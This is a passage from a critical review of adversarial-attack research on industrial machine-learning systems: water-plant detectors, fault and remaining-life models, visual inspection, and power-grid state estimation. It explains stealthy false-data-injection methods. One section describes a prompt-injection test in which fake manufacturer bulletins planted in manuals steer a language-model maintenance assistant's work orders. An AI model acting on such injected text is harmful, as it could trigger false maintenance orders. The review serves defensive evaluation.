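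This evidence comes from one small testbed with real liquid and industrial equipment. It is the strongest evidence here that an attacker can evade a learned detector while disturbing a physical process, but the researchers tested only their own detectors and deliberately left out ones based on physical rules. A rule that limits the time between a command and a valve's response might be an easy way to catch some of these delays, and Pasikhani and colleagues suggest a similar defence.

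### Poisoning the detector

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied poisoning of industrial detectors in 2021, and extended the work with Demetrio in 2022. They targeted neural networks that keep learning from new readings while in use, aiming to train the detector to accept a later attack as normal. Such networks are easier to poison in one respect, because an intruder who can falsify live readings doesn't also need access to the archive. Moradpoor and colleagues report that both of the team's algorithms succeeded on artificial data and on data from SWaT, and Mustafa and colleagues add that the work used seven of the recorded SWaT attacks. The SWaT data came from a real plant, but the experiment was run on recordings.

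Moradpoor and colleagues also flipped labels in the training data from their simulated plant. Their attacker could flip up to 70% of the labels. One version chose records at random, and a targeted version chose those farthest from the boundary between normal and attack records, which are the clearest examples of each.

| Detector | Correct labels (AUC) | Random flipping | Targeted flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
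| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

At low rates, targeted flipping is worse than random flipping, although the table seems to show the opposite. When 30% of the labels are flipped at random, 70 of every 100 attack records still have the correct label, and the model can learn from the majority. At 50% the labels carry no information, which is probably why the AUC is close to 0.5. Targeted flipping did damage before half of the labels were wrong, and it mostly made the detectors miss attacks. The support vector machine withstood more flipping than logistic regression did.

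Moradpoor and colleagues also report that logistic regression missed 12 attack records before random flipping and 11,993 after it. The test set contains exactly 11,993 normal records, so the researchers may have mixed up the two classes, and the AUC figures seem more reliable. This experiment didn't include a defence either. It seems very unlikely that an intruder could rewrite half of a plant's labels undetected, and many plants have no labelled attacks to rewrite.

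*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, from August 2026, is more useful for ordinary plants because its eleven detectors train only on normal operation. The attacker adds recorded attacks to the training data as if they were normal. This can also happen by accident, for instance when someone exports a month of data from the historian and overlooks an incident. The attacker knows which readings the detectors use but cannot alter the data used to set the alarm threshold or run the final test.

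The experiment used SWaT recordings and contaminated the training data by 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of its original size. At one row per second, 1% is about 46 minutes of readings. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | How it judges new readings | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
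|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds a sequence of 30 rows | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of the nearest 20 training rows | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training rows | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilds a single row | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
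| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around normal rows | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal components (PCA) | Rebuilds a row from the main linear patterns | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histogram detector | How common each reading is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Cluster detector | Distance to groups of similar rows | 0.75 | 39% | 0.18 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a row | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
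| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

Contamination of 1% cut the scores of several of the best detectors by half or more. The local outlier factor fell from 0.88 to 0.40, nearest neighbours from 0.85 to 0.34, the angle-based detector from 0.87 to 0.31 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.57 at 10% contamination.

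The neighbour-based detectors failed because they score each row using only the training rows closest to it. The nearest-neighbours method measures the distance to the fifth-closest training row, so five planted rows that resemble a future attack are enough to make that attack look normal. PCA uses patterns across all the training data, which a few bad rows barely change. The isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 rows, so at 1% contamination a tree contains two or three planted rows on average, which probably explains why its score never fell.

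The experiment may exaggerate the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers randomly split the rows between training and testing. A planted row could therefore be almost identical to a test row recorded one second later in the same attack. A real attacker would have to plant records that closely resemble an attack that hasn't happened yet. That seems possible for someone who can simulate the plant, but it is harder than copying rows from a file.

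The study also planted the attack rows closest to the average of normal operation. At low rates, these often did less harm than randomly chosen attack rows. A row close to that average isn't necessarily close to the attack the intruder wants to hide. Adding random noise to normal rows had little effect on any detector, but the noise was small (0.15 standard deviations), and an attacker would be more likely to push readings steadily in one direction.

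PCA and the support vector machine look like the best compromise on these figures. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, while nearest neighbours took more than four minutes. But PCA missed 31% of attack rows even with clean training data, and the isolation forest, which contamination didn't hurt at all, missed 42%. A plant that chose its detector only for resistance to poisoning could end up with one that misses more attacks when the training data is clean.

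The study did not test any method of finding or removing the planted rows. After each contamination, it reset every detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled data that included known attacks. A plant may not have such data, and the detectors that held up here could do worse if their thresholds were set using the same contaminated archive.

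## What has been tested in manufacturing?

Factories use models to diagnose faults, predict when machines will fail and inspect products. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on three years of readings from an industrial press could predict failures up to a month ahead. The attacker may be an intruder, as in a waterworks, but could also be a supplier with bad parts to sell or a contractor who profits from needless repairs. None of the attacks on models described below took place on a production line, and nearly all altered stored data.

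### Fault diagnosis and the one-variable attack

In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) tested how often an intruder who controls a single sensor can fool a fault classifier. Their attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It changes one variable at a time, leaving the others unchanged, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The limit on the change is a percentage of the variable's own value, so with a 10% limit, a reading of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 can move by up to 0.06.

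The attack is also designed to be hard to notice. Because nobody can picture 52 variables at once, engineers often compress them into a two- or three-dimensional plot. The attack first changes the variables that move a record's point on this plot the least. In one test, this order reduced the average visible shift from 0.110 to 0.007.

Zhuo and colleagues used two datasets. One came from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and covered normal operation and 21 faults, with about 500 records of each. The other had 1,941 records of defects on steel plates, described by measurements such as brightness and area. Of the three classifiers they built, a neural network was the most accurate and the easiest to attack. On the chemical plant data, it classified 75.8% of the test records correctly. Changing one variable by up to 10% fooled it on 36.5% of the records it had classified correctly,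 and changes of up to 20% fooled it on 62.6%. These attacks would therefore reduce its accuracy over all the test records to about 48% and 28%, respectively.

These rates count any wrong label as a success, even if the mistake would hardly matter. Fault 4, for example, is a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and the attack mostly changed its label to fault 11, a random variation in the same temperature. An engineer sent to look for fault 11 would still check the cooling water. In the steel data, all seven classes are defects, so no attack could make a bad plate pass as a good one.

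Some of the faults were barely detectable even without an attack. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15 because earlier researchers had found too little information in the data to detect them. Zhuo and colleagues included all three, and fault 15 was one of the easiest to attack. When a classifier labels such a record correctly, it is probably close to guessing, so a small change to the record is enough to make the label wrong.

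Zhuo and colleagues also compared their attack with projected gradient descent, which used full knowledge of the model and could change every variable. For the same straight-line distance, the one-variable attack did about as well on the plant data and better on the steel data. The gradient attack was probably poorly set up for this measure of distance, because an attacker who can change every variable is free to change only one, and so should be able to do at least as well.

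Their defence, a form of adversarial training, alters only the half of the variables that most affect the model's error, whereas the usual method alters all of them. It made the one-variable attack less successful and raised accuracy by 0.63 percentage points on the plant data (about 21 test records) and 0.16 on the steel data (about one record), so the gain may be due to chance. The usual method held up better against large changes but was about two percentage points less accurate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) extends the comparison to six attacks and five defences on the same plant data, and proposes using several defences together.

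In a real factory, the attacker would need control of a sensor or its connection, and access to the classifier, or a good copy of it, to practise on. A successful attack could delay a repair or send the engineer to the wrong machine. But one altered reading may contradict the other 51, so a simple consistency check could catch it.

Direct sabotage looks easier. The simulated plant shuts down if, for example, the reactor temperature or the pressure gets too high. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) attacks the plant's sensors directly and measures the lost running time. *Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation* (2020) looks for the fewest sensors and actuators an attacker must control to stop the plant. Both studies used simulations, whereas Zhuo and colleagues tested the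 one-variable attack only on recorded data.

### Remaining machine life

Maintenance models estimate how many hours or cycles a machine has left. Researchers often test them on C-MAPSS, a dataset that NASA generated with an aircraft engine simulator. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked three neural networks trained on this data. They used the fast gradient sign method and its repeated version, the basic iterative method, and could change each reading by up to 0.3 on a normalised scale.

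The table gives each network's typical error (root mean square) in predicted hours. The middle columns are calculated from the percentage increases Mode and Hoque report. For the last column, they computed the attack on one of the other networks.

| Network | No attack | Single step | Repeated steps | Repeated steps, best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 8 | 26 | 39 | 31 |
| LSTM | 6 | 19 | 32 | 28 |
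| GRU | 6 | 17 | 32 | 24 |

For one engine, the CNN's estimate fell from 132 hours to 97 after the single-step attack and to 78 after the repeated one. The repeated attack could bring maintenance forward by more than two days of running time. The transfer results are surprisingly strong, but all the networks learned from the same dataset, which an outsider would rarely have.

Attacks that delay a repair are more dangerous, but the evidence that they work is weaker. In the paper's example of an overestimate, the engine numbers are mixed up and the percentages don't match the hours. In another example, the GRU's estimate stayed almost level for over 100 cycles, which could hide early wear. However, the attacks only maximised the error and did not aim for a late warning.

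Mode and Hoque imagine an attacker who connects a device to the aircraft's internal network and rewrites the readings. In a factory, a maintenance contractor with similar access could gain paid work by causing early replacements, but could also just recommend them. A saboteur would prefer a late warning. These attackers may not need gradients; Mode and Hoque say their earlier work showed that small amounts of random noise could badly distort the estimates. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019) tests continuous and intermittent false data on the same three kinds of neural network.

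Other work has mostly used the same weak single-step attack. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, used it against a model that assesses a machine's condition. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) used it against models that predict bearing life. The 2025 paper attributes these models' robustness to a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, and to physical constraints during training. All of these tests used recorded data.

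A more demanding test comes from Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*. They used one fixed perturbation for every C-MAPSS record, so the attacker didn't have to compute a new one each time. It shifted the predicted life by 65.3 cycles on average. With no defence, it made 70.2% of healthy records look as if they required immediate maintenance. (A record counted as healthy if the engine had more than 60 cycles left.)

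The defence relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life can't rise by itself or fall faster than the machine runs. If an engine had 80 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 70 now. The defence takes the last 30 accepted predictions, subtracts the cycles run since each one, and compares the median of the results with the new prediction. If the gap is too large, a person has to decide. The table gives the share of healthy records on which each attack caused a false maintenance order.

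| Defence | Fixed perturbation | Attacker who adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when copies of the model disagree | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Detector of unusual readings | 0% | 50.4% |
| Check against past predictions | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector of unusual readings looks perfect only when the attacker doesn't take it into account. The check against past predictions works much better against an attacker who does, and it sent only 2.7% of unaltered records to a person. But the attacker in the last column gets a single attempt. With repeated attempts, an attacker can lower each prediction slightly, and because the check accepts these predictions, its reference falls with them. An idealised attacker of this kind caused false orders on 63.8% of healthy records. This is still a test on recorded data from simulated engines.

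### A language model that orders maintenance

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested prompt injection against an assistant built on Qwen3-14B, a language model that anyone can download and run. The assistant receives the estimate of remaining life, looks up passages in maintenance manuals and writes a work order. The researchers added 200 malicious passages to the manuals, some in plain text and others disguised, for example with lookalike letters. One passage imitates a manufacturer's bulletin and calls for the unit to be replaced immediately.

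They compared the assistant's decisions with a fixed rule, which uses an interval of 27.9 cycles on either side of an engine's predicted remaining life. The rule orders immediate maintenance if the whole interval is below 25 cycles, nothing if it is all above 60, and an inspection otherwise. An engine with a predicted 70 cycles left has an interval from 42.1 to 97.9, so it gets an inspection regardless of the false bulletin. The table's last column covers the fixed sensor perturbation.

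| Setup | Disagreed with the rule, no attack | Injection set the urgency | Injection changed another field | Sensor attack caused a harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 39% | 76% | 0% |
| Defensive prompt that includes the rule | 41% | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Prompt and urgency check | 0% | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| Prompt, urgency check and check against past predictions | 0% | 0% | 16% | 12% |

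The undefended assistant was of little use even without an attacker, because it ordered an overhaul in all 300 ordinary cases. The zero in its last column therefore doesn't show robustness, since the test never counted an overhaul as harmful. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because some of the orders that matched the attacker's aim might have matched without the injected text.

The urgency check compares the assistant's decision with the rule, rejects any disagreement and prompts the assistant again. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that this stops these injections by definition, because the rule now decides the urgency. But the check makes the sensor attack worse, because it makes the assistant follow the false estimate. Without the check, the assistant ordered a precautionary inspection in 102 of the 300 attacked cases.

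Under this rule, even an engine predicted to have no cycles left gets only an inspection, because its interval reaches up to 27.9, which is above 25. The rule would order immediate maintenance only if the predicted life were below −2.9 cycles. Either the attacks pushed predictions that low or the experiment used a slightly different rule, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The first column also doesn't show how often an engineer would have disagreed with the assistant.

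Injected text could also change the part number, the technician's qualification or the date without changing the urgency. The urgency check can't detect this. A separate check on whether a value came from a retrieved document reduced successful attacks of this kind to zero.

A parts supplier could plausibly attempt such an attack to increase sales, since suppliers already send factories manuals and bulletins. Sending the false bulletin to a maintenance planner would be simpler, but the planner might question it, whereas an AI assistant could act on it before anyone reads it. The test used real answers from a real language model, but the engine data came from files and the manuals from templates. No work order reached a factory, so the test belongs at the recorded-data level.

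### Visual inspection

*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest inspection test, which used models that check the upper part of a Philips baby's soother for defects. The researchers altered images of the product with attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The models classified 93% to 98% of the unaltered images correctly. Three attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, reduced this to below 30%, while a fourth reduced it only to 84%.

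Overall accuracy doesn't show how many defective parts would pass. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parts are defective and the attack makes the model wrong about 70% of both good and defective parts. The model would pass 14 defective parts but also reject 686 good ones, and the factory would soon stop the line. A sensible attacker would alter only the images of defective parts, but the test doesn't give a success rate for that.

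Rožanec and colleagues found that blurring or compressing the images restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, an attack designed to make very small changes. The same filters failed against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Adversarial training was the most reliable defence they tested. They call their setup a testbed, but they ran the attacks on recorded data by altering image files.

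The attacker in this scenario has compromised the inspection camera, perhaps to ship unsafe goods or damage the manufacturer's reputation. An attacker with that control could simply replace the picture of a defective part with one of a good part, or change "reject" to "pass" in the inspection record. A supplier that controls only the part would need a physical mark that works under the factory's lighting and at different angles. Tests on altered image files can't show whether such a mark exists, and repairing or polishing over the defect might be cheaper than making one.

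Tests on steel surfaces are even further from this goal. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) evaluates four image classifiers on pictures altered in controlled ways, which seem to represent ordinary disturbances rather than an attacker. All six of its classes are types of defect, so, as with the steel plates above, a classifier can only mistake one defect for another.

### Robots and production lines

Some newer robot models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. An attacker might try to damage a product or stop the line by changing what the robot sees or adding text to its instructions. But anyone close enough to put a misleading label in front of the robot could probably also move the part it is meant to pick up. Hiding text in a digital work order makes more sense, because an attacker could do it remotely.

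Chigullapally and colleagues point out that an arm that works flawlessly in simulation may grip incorrectly on a factory floor. An attack that works on a simulated arm could therefore fail on a physical one, and a small error that is harmless in simulation could make a real arm drop a part.

The literature search on manufacturing covered fault diagnosis, estimates of remaining machine life, and visual inspection. It did not cover robots, chip production, 3D-printed parts or live production lines, so tests in those areas may well exist.

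The trade article *Deepfakes can compromise AI-driven industrial systems* reports that Trend Micro, a security company, analysed the weaknesses of a laboratory in Italy that makes toy mobile phones. The laboratory is closer to a production line than the datasets are. The main problems were in the supply chain. Outside consultants and employees had built custom devices containing third-party software, which an attacker could use to insert malicious components. The machines could then malfunction without anyone having to fool a model.

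## What has been tested in electricity and other energy systems?

A grid operator needs to know how much power is flowing through every line, but meters are noisy and some lines have none. A program called a state estimator uses the available readings to calculate the most likely condition of the whole network. Other programs use this estimate to decide, for example, which generator should produce more. Much of the research on attacks in the energy sector starts from the state estimator, although the standard version is a fixed calculation that doesn't learn from data.

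Nearly all the tests below use IEEE test systems, which are published model grids identified by their number of buses (the junctions where lines meet). Researchers typically calculate thousands of snapshots of such a grid with a power-flow program, add meter noise and then alter the readings. The altered readings don't affect the simulated grid, so unless stated otherwise these tests belong at the level of recorded data.

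### State estimation and its error check

In a common simplified form, the estimator treats the grid as linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the meter readings, x is the state and e is the meter noise. The state consists of voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage at each bus is ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. Power flows from a bus with a larger angle to one with a smaller angle. The matrix H gives the effect of each angle on each reading. Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

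There are more readings than unknown angles, so the estimator chooses the state x̂ that best fits the readings. It raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between the actual readings z and the values Hx̂ calculated from that state, has a size ‖z − Hx̂‖ above a threshold. Operators set the threshold so that ordinary noise rarely causes an alarm.

For example, suppose three buses are connected in a triangle, bus 3 is the reference, and the flow on each line equals the difference in angle between its ends. Meters measure the flows from bus 1 to bus 3, bus 2 to bus 3, and bus 1 to bus 2, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the angles at buses 1 and 2 are 0.10 and 0.04, the readings without noise are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06.

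Suppose an intruder raises only the first reading, to 0.12. The readings are now inconsistent, because 0.12 − 0.04 is 0.08 and the third meter still reads 0.06. If the meters are equally accurate, the best-fitting angles are about 0.113 and 0.047. Each reading is then off by about 0.0067, so the residual is √3 × 0.0067, or about 0.0115, which sets off the alarm if the threshold is 0.01.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to avoid this. The attacker first chooses the error c to introduce into the estimate, and then adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual stays the same:

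‖(z + a) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖(z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

For an error of 0.02 in the first angle, c = (0.02, 0) and a = (0.02, 0, 0.02). The readings become 0.12, 0.04 and 0.08, which fit angles of 0.12 and 0.04 exactly. The false data therefore add no residual and would not change one that noise had already produced.

The attacker often needs only a few meters, because changing the angle at one bus affects only the readings near it. On the 300-bus grid, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually introduce a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 of the 1,122 meters. Small grids are also vulnerable. With m meters and n unknown angles, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out some undetectable attack. In the triangle, any two of the three meters are enough.

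The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker must know H, which Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge is generally hard to obtain, and must alter the readings before the estimator uses them. More importantly, the 2009 result defeats a linear estimator, which contains no learned model.

### Fooling the estimator and a learned detector together

Such false data obey the laws of the circuit but may describe a condition the grid is rarely in. If the first angle never exceeds 0.11 when the second is 0.04, a model trained on past readings can learn to flag 0.12 as suspicious. Such detectors can work very well against the attacks they were trained on. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three kinds of detector on ordinary false data in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, and the detectors' F1 scores on that type of data ranged from 0.96 to 1.00.

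To evade the detector too, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the false data, so the operator receives z + a + δ. The detector must classify these readings as normal, and the residual must stay below its threshold. Early attacks with the fast gradient sign method met only the first condition. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, meet both by allowing only perturbations of the form δ = Hd, where d is a further change to the estimated state. This is a case of the linear rules that ConAML uses. The attacker then

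minimises ‖d‖ + λ · max(ρ₁ − ρ₀, 0)

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the detector's raw scores for "attacked" and "normal", and λ balances the two terms. This adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack. The perturbation may change only the angles that the original false data already changed, so the attacker needs no extra meters.

The total change to the readings is now H(c + d), so the attacker evades the detector by causing a different error from the one intended. In the triangle, the attacker changes only the first angle. If the detector accepts values up to 0.11, the attacker has to reduce the false angle from 0.12 to 0.11 and loses half of the intended error. An attacker who controls several angles has more ways to evade the detector but may still have to give up some of the effect.

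*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between evading the detector and preserving the attack's physical effect. Strengthening a perturbation to an image quickly raises the success rate while hardly changing the picture, but on a grid, a stronger perturbation can undo the physical effect of the attack it is supposed to hide. A success rate based only on the detector's output therefore overstates the threat, because it would include cases in which almost no false data remained.

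*LESSON* (2024) extends these attacks to detectors that also report where the false data are. As in most of this work, the attacker knows a great deal. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector and access to up to half of the state variables, which they describe as a worst case. In the studies reviewed in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), the attacker usually has full knowledge of the grid in real time.

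### Changing the detector and the grid

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that makes this knowledge go out of date. The operator runs a pool of neural networks instead of one and takes a majority vote. To create each network, the operator copies the same detector, randomly changes its parameters and retrains it on a different set of false data. Some networks also undergo adversarial training. The operator replaces the whole pool at intervals. In simulations on grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses, the pool detected adversarial false data with up to 94.2% accuracy.

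The second part of the defence changes the grid itself. Devices on some lines can adjust the lines' reactance, which is their opposition to alternating current. This changes H, so false data calculated from the old H no longer fit the new one.

In the triangle, cutting the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 by a fifth makes its flow 1.25 times the difference in angle. An error of 0.02 in the first angle should now raise the third reading by 0.025, but the old attack raises it by only 0.02. The mismatch adds a residual of about 0.0025, far less than the 0.0115 from altering a single meter, and noise could easily hide it. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that changes in reactance must be large to work alone. Large changes are expensive because they move the grid away from its cheapest way of operating.

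Combining moderate changes in reactance with a retrained pool raised the accuracy above 99%, but the attacker in this test knew only the old line settings and the old detector. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changing the settings every few hours is enough to stop an outsider from learning the new ones from the readings. An intruder who can read the operator's files could find the new settings there instead.

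### Forged readings that are too clean

An attacker who doesn't know H may be able to learn what normal readings look like from old records. Liu, Wu and Liu tested three published attacks of this kind, which replace all the readings with ones produced by a neural network. The attacker sits between the substations and the control centre and has past readings but no model of the grid. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) uses a similar approach and adds physical constraints to the neural network.

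The usual residual check detected only 1% to 5% of the forged snapshots, about the same share as it wrongly flagged among genuine ones. Of the three kinds of detector trained on ordinary false data, one found no forged snapshots in any of the six combinations of attack and grid, and the best had F1 scores of only 0.52 to 0.69.

However, the forged readings agreed with one another too well. Liu, Wu and Liu used a version of the residual check that squares each leftover error, divides it by the variance of the meter's normal noise and adds up the results. On the 14-bus grid, the median total was 40.2 for genuine snapshots and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the three attacks. The check raised an alarm above 56.9.

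A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reading for each condition and leaves out noise it can't predict. If the true flow is 2.50, a real meter might report 2.49, 2.52 and 2.50 in turn, while the forger's network reports 2.50 every time.

The remedy is to raise an alarm when the total is unusually low as well as when it is high. This check detected 89% to 93% of the forged snapshots on the 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, with about 4% false alarms. It requires no examples of attacks and takes less than a microsecond per snapshot. The team also tested whether an attacker could evade it by stopping the forger's training early, before the output became too clean. Detection fell for a while, but never below 61%, and the usual check detected many of the forgeries at that stage.

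The demand patterns came from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, but the grids, the meter noise and the readings were simulated. Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the noise did not have the standard independent, bell-shaped distribution.

More importantly, Liu, Wu and Liu leave out attackers who adapt to the new check. Such an attacker could add random noise to the forged readings, and old records would probably reveal roughly how much each meter needs. The low-total alarm takes so few resources to run that it still seems worth having, but the 99% detection rate applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

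### Hiding a damaged line

In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker much less access to the detector, a group of three neural networks that the control centre uses to identify lines someone has cut or tampered with. The attacker damages lines in one area, blocks the readings from that area and alters a few readings from neighbouring buses to make the detector miss damaged lines and report intact ones as damaged.

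The attacker trains a surrogate on local meter readings and some of the detector's past outputs, obtained by eavesdropping, and never queries the detector while preparing the false readings. A second network corrects for the fact that the surrogate's input differs from the detector's, since the attacker can read the blocked meters and the control centre can't. Another program, trained by trial and error, chooses which readings to alter, and projected gradient descent sets the size of each change.

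The table covers attacks that could alter up to nine readings, each by at most 25% of its value. An attempt succeeded if the detector found every damaged line from the original readings but missed at least one from the altered readings.

| Attack | Queries the detector | Success, 30-bus grid | Success, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | No | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Single gradient step on the surrogate | No | 66.3% | 6.9% |
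| Projected gradient descent on the surrogate | No | 53.5% | 44.4% |
| ZOO | Yes | 70.5% | 41.4% |
| ALA, another query attack | Yes | 69.0% | 22.1% |
| HKD-ACPA | No | 74.0% | 46.3% |

A good surrogate can evidently make up for the lack of queries, at least when the attacker can alter only a few readings. But with 12 or 15 altered readings on the smaller grid, both query attacks did more damage than HKD-ACPA.

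The single gradient step had a success rate of only 6.9%, but it made the detector report 61% of the intact lines in the area as damaged, up from 30%. A detector that reports nearly every line as damaged misses few damaged ones, which keeps the success rate low. The false alarms could be as unhelpful to a repair crew as missed lines, but the success rate doesn't include them.

Even without an attack, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of the 1,000 test cases on the 30-bus grid and 408 of the 1,000 on the 118-bus grid. The attack success rates cover only those cases, so HKD-ACPA hid a line that the detector would otherwise have found in about 190 of the 1,000 cases on each grid.

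The attack requires far more than a few false readings, because the attacker needs physical access or control of switches to cut lines. The sudden loss of all readings from an area would also alert the operator. The attacker can hope to hide only which line has been damaged, which could delay the repair.

The perturbations are also limited in number and size, but they don't have to satisfy the power-flow equations, so a consistency check like the estimator's might expose many of them. Ren and colleagues suggest such a check as a defence, along with authenticating the most influential meters nearby and encrypting the detector's outputs or making them less precise. They leave physics-based detection of the attack for future work.

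### Faults and stability

Other models classify what is happening on the grid, for instance whether a line has a fault or whether the voltage will recover after a disturbance. *A Practical Adversarial Attack on Contingency Detection of Smart Energy Systems* (2021) describes an early attack on such a model. On a simulated 9-bus grid, a neural network detected a fault promptly from voltage readings, but no longer did so after a black-box attack altered the readings. A program that had learned by trial and error tuned the changes, which had to respect a physical constraint.

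Researchers disagree about which attacker is realistic here. *QSTAformer* (2025) uses projected gradient descent, a related method with momentum, and Carlini and Wagner's attack to test a model that judges short-term voltage stability. The attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and the paper leaves out black-box attacks on the grounds that they pose a limited threat to power systems. Wang and colleagues leave out white-box attacks as unrealistic.

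Both can be right, because the first is about how much damage an attacker could do and the second is about how likely the attacker is to have the necessary access. But the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that a defence that works against an attacker with partial knowledge may still fail against one with a good surrogate model, so leaving out black-box attacks seems a mistake.

The random changes in the table above succeeded about a quarter of the time, so studies should include them as a comparison. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) does this for ordinary models and for models designed for quantum computers. It uses simulated grids and a set of power-system recordings known as the MSU/ORNL data, and reports that the choice of evaluation can decide the outcome. If a model's score improves as the permitted perturbation grows, the paper treats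 this as a sign of a faulty test. An attacker with a larger limit can still use the smaller changes, so the search for an attack must have stopped too early.

The same benchmark includes a poisoning attack that flips 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels at random. These rates are more plausible than the 70% that Moradpoor and colleagues allowed for their simulated water plant, but an intruder would still have to alter many records.

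### Forecasts and electricity meters

Grid operators schedule power stations according to forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. If a forecast of wind power is too high, the operator may keep too little other generation ready. An attacker might be able to cause such an error without access to the control network, because a forecasting model may take its weather data from an outside supplier. But the error becomes obvious once the real output is known, so the attack has to do its damage in the hours before that. Operators also already keep reserves for ordinary forecasting errors.

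A Russian review lists many studies of adversarial attacks on energy systems, including 2021 work on attacking solar forecasts, 2024 work on attacking wind forecasts, and a 2023 defence for demand forecasts that uses Bayesian learning to represent the model's uncertainty. A 2025 framework aims to protect wind forecasts from attacks.

An error in a forecast matters only if it changes what the operator does. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* mentions one study that attacked a forecast of the grid's inertia (its resistance to sudden changes in frequency) and measured the damage as higher operating costs. This seems a better measure than the percentage error, because the same error may cost far more during a cold evening peak than on a mild night.

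The Russian review also lists evasion and poisoning attacks on models that detect electricity theft. A customer is an unusually plausible attacker, with the meter at home and money to save on every unit it fails to record. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter already mentioned an online video that showed people how to tamper with their meters. Like an attacker of the estimator, the customer has to weigh a larger gain against a higher risk of detection. Someone who uses 20 units a day may be caught if they report 8, but could be safe reporting 15, which saves much less.

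### Learned control of the grid

The tests of learned controllers used simulators in which each action changes the grid, so they rank one level higher than those above.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) attacked a controller that had learned by trial and error to regulate the voltage on a simulated 123-bus distribution network. Over 50 test runs, the single-step gradient method caused the larger drop in the controller's average reward, which is the score it had learned to maximise. But projected gradient descent caused substantially more voltage violations, in which the voltage leaves its permitted range. Violations matter more to customers, so ranking the attacks by lost reward would put the less harmful one first.

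The single-step attack also made the largest permitted change to more than 92% of the voltage readings it altered. An operator might notice so many large, simultaneous changes. As a defence, the researchers trained two more controllers, one against each attack, and tested each controller against both. Testing against both is useful because a controller can learn to resist only the attack it was trained on.

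Other work uses Grid2Op, an open simulator built for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Controllers in the simulator relieve overloaded lines, for instance by changing how lines connect at substations. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) used a second program to disturb one controller's observations of a 14-bus grid, including generation, demand and line flows. The paper then mapped where on the grid the controller was most vulnerable. An operator could use such a map to decide which meters to protect first.

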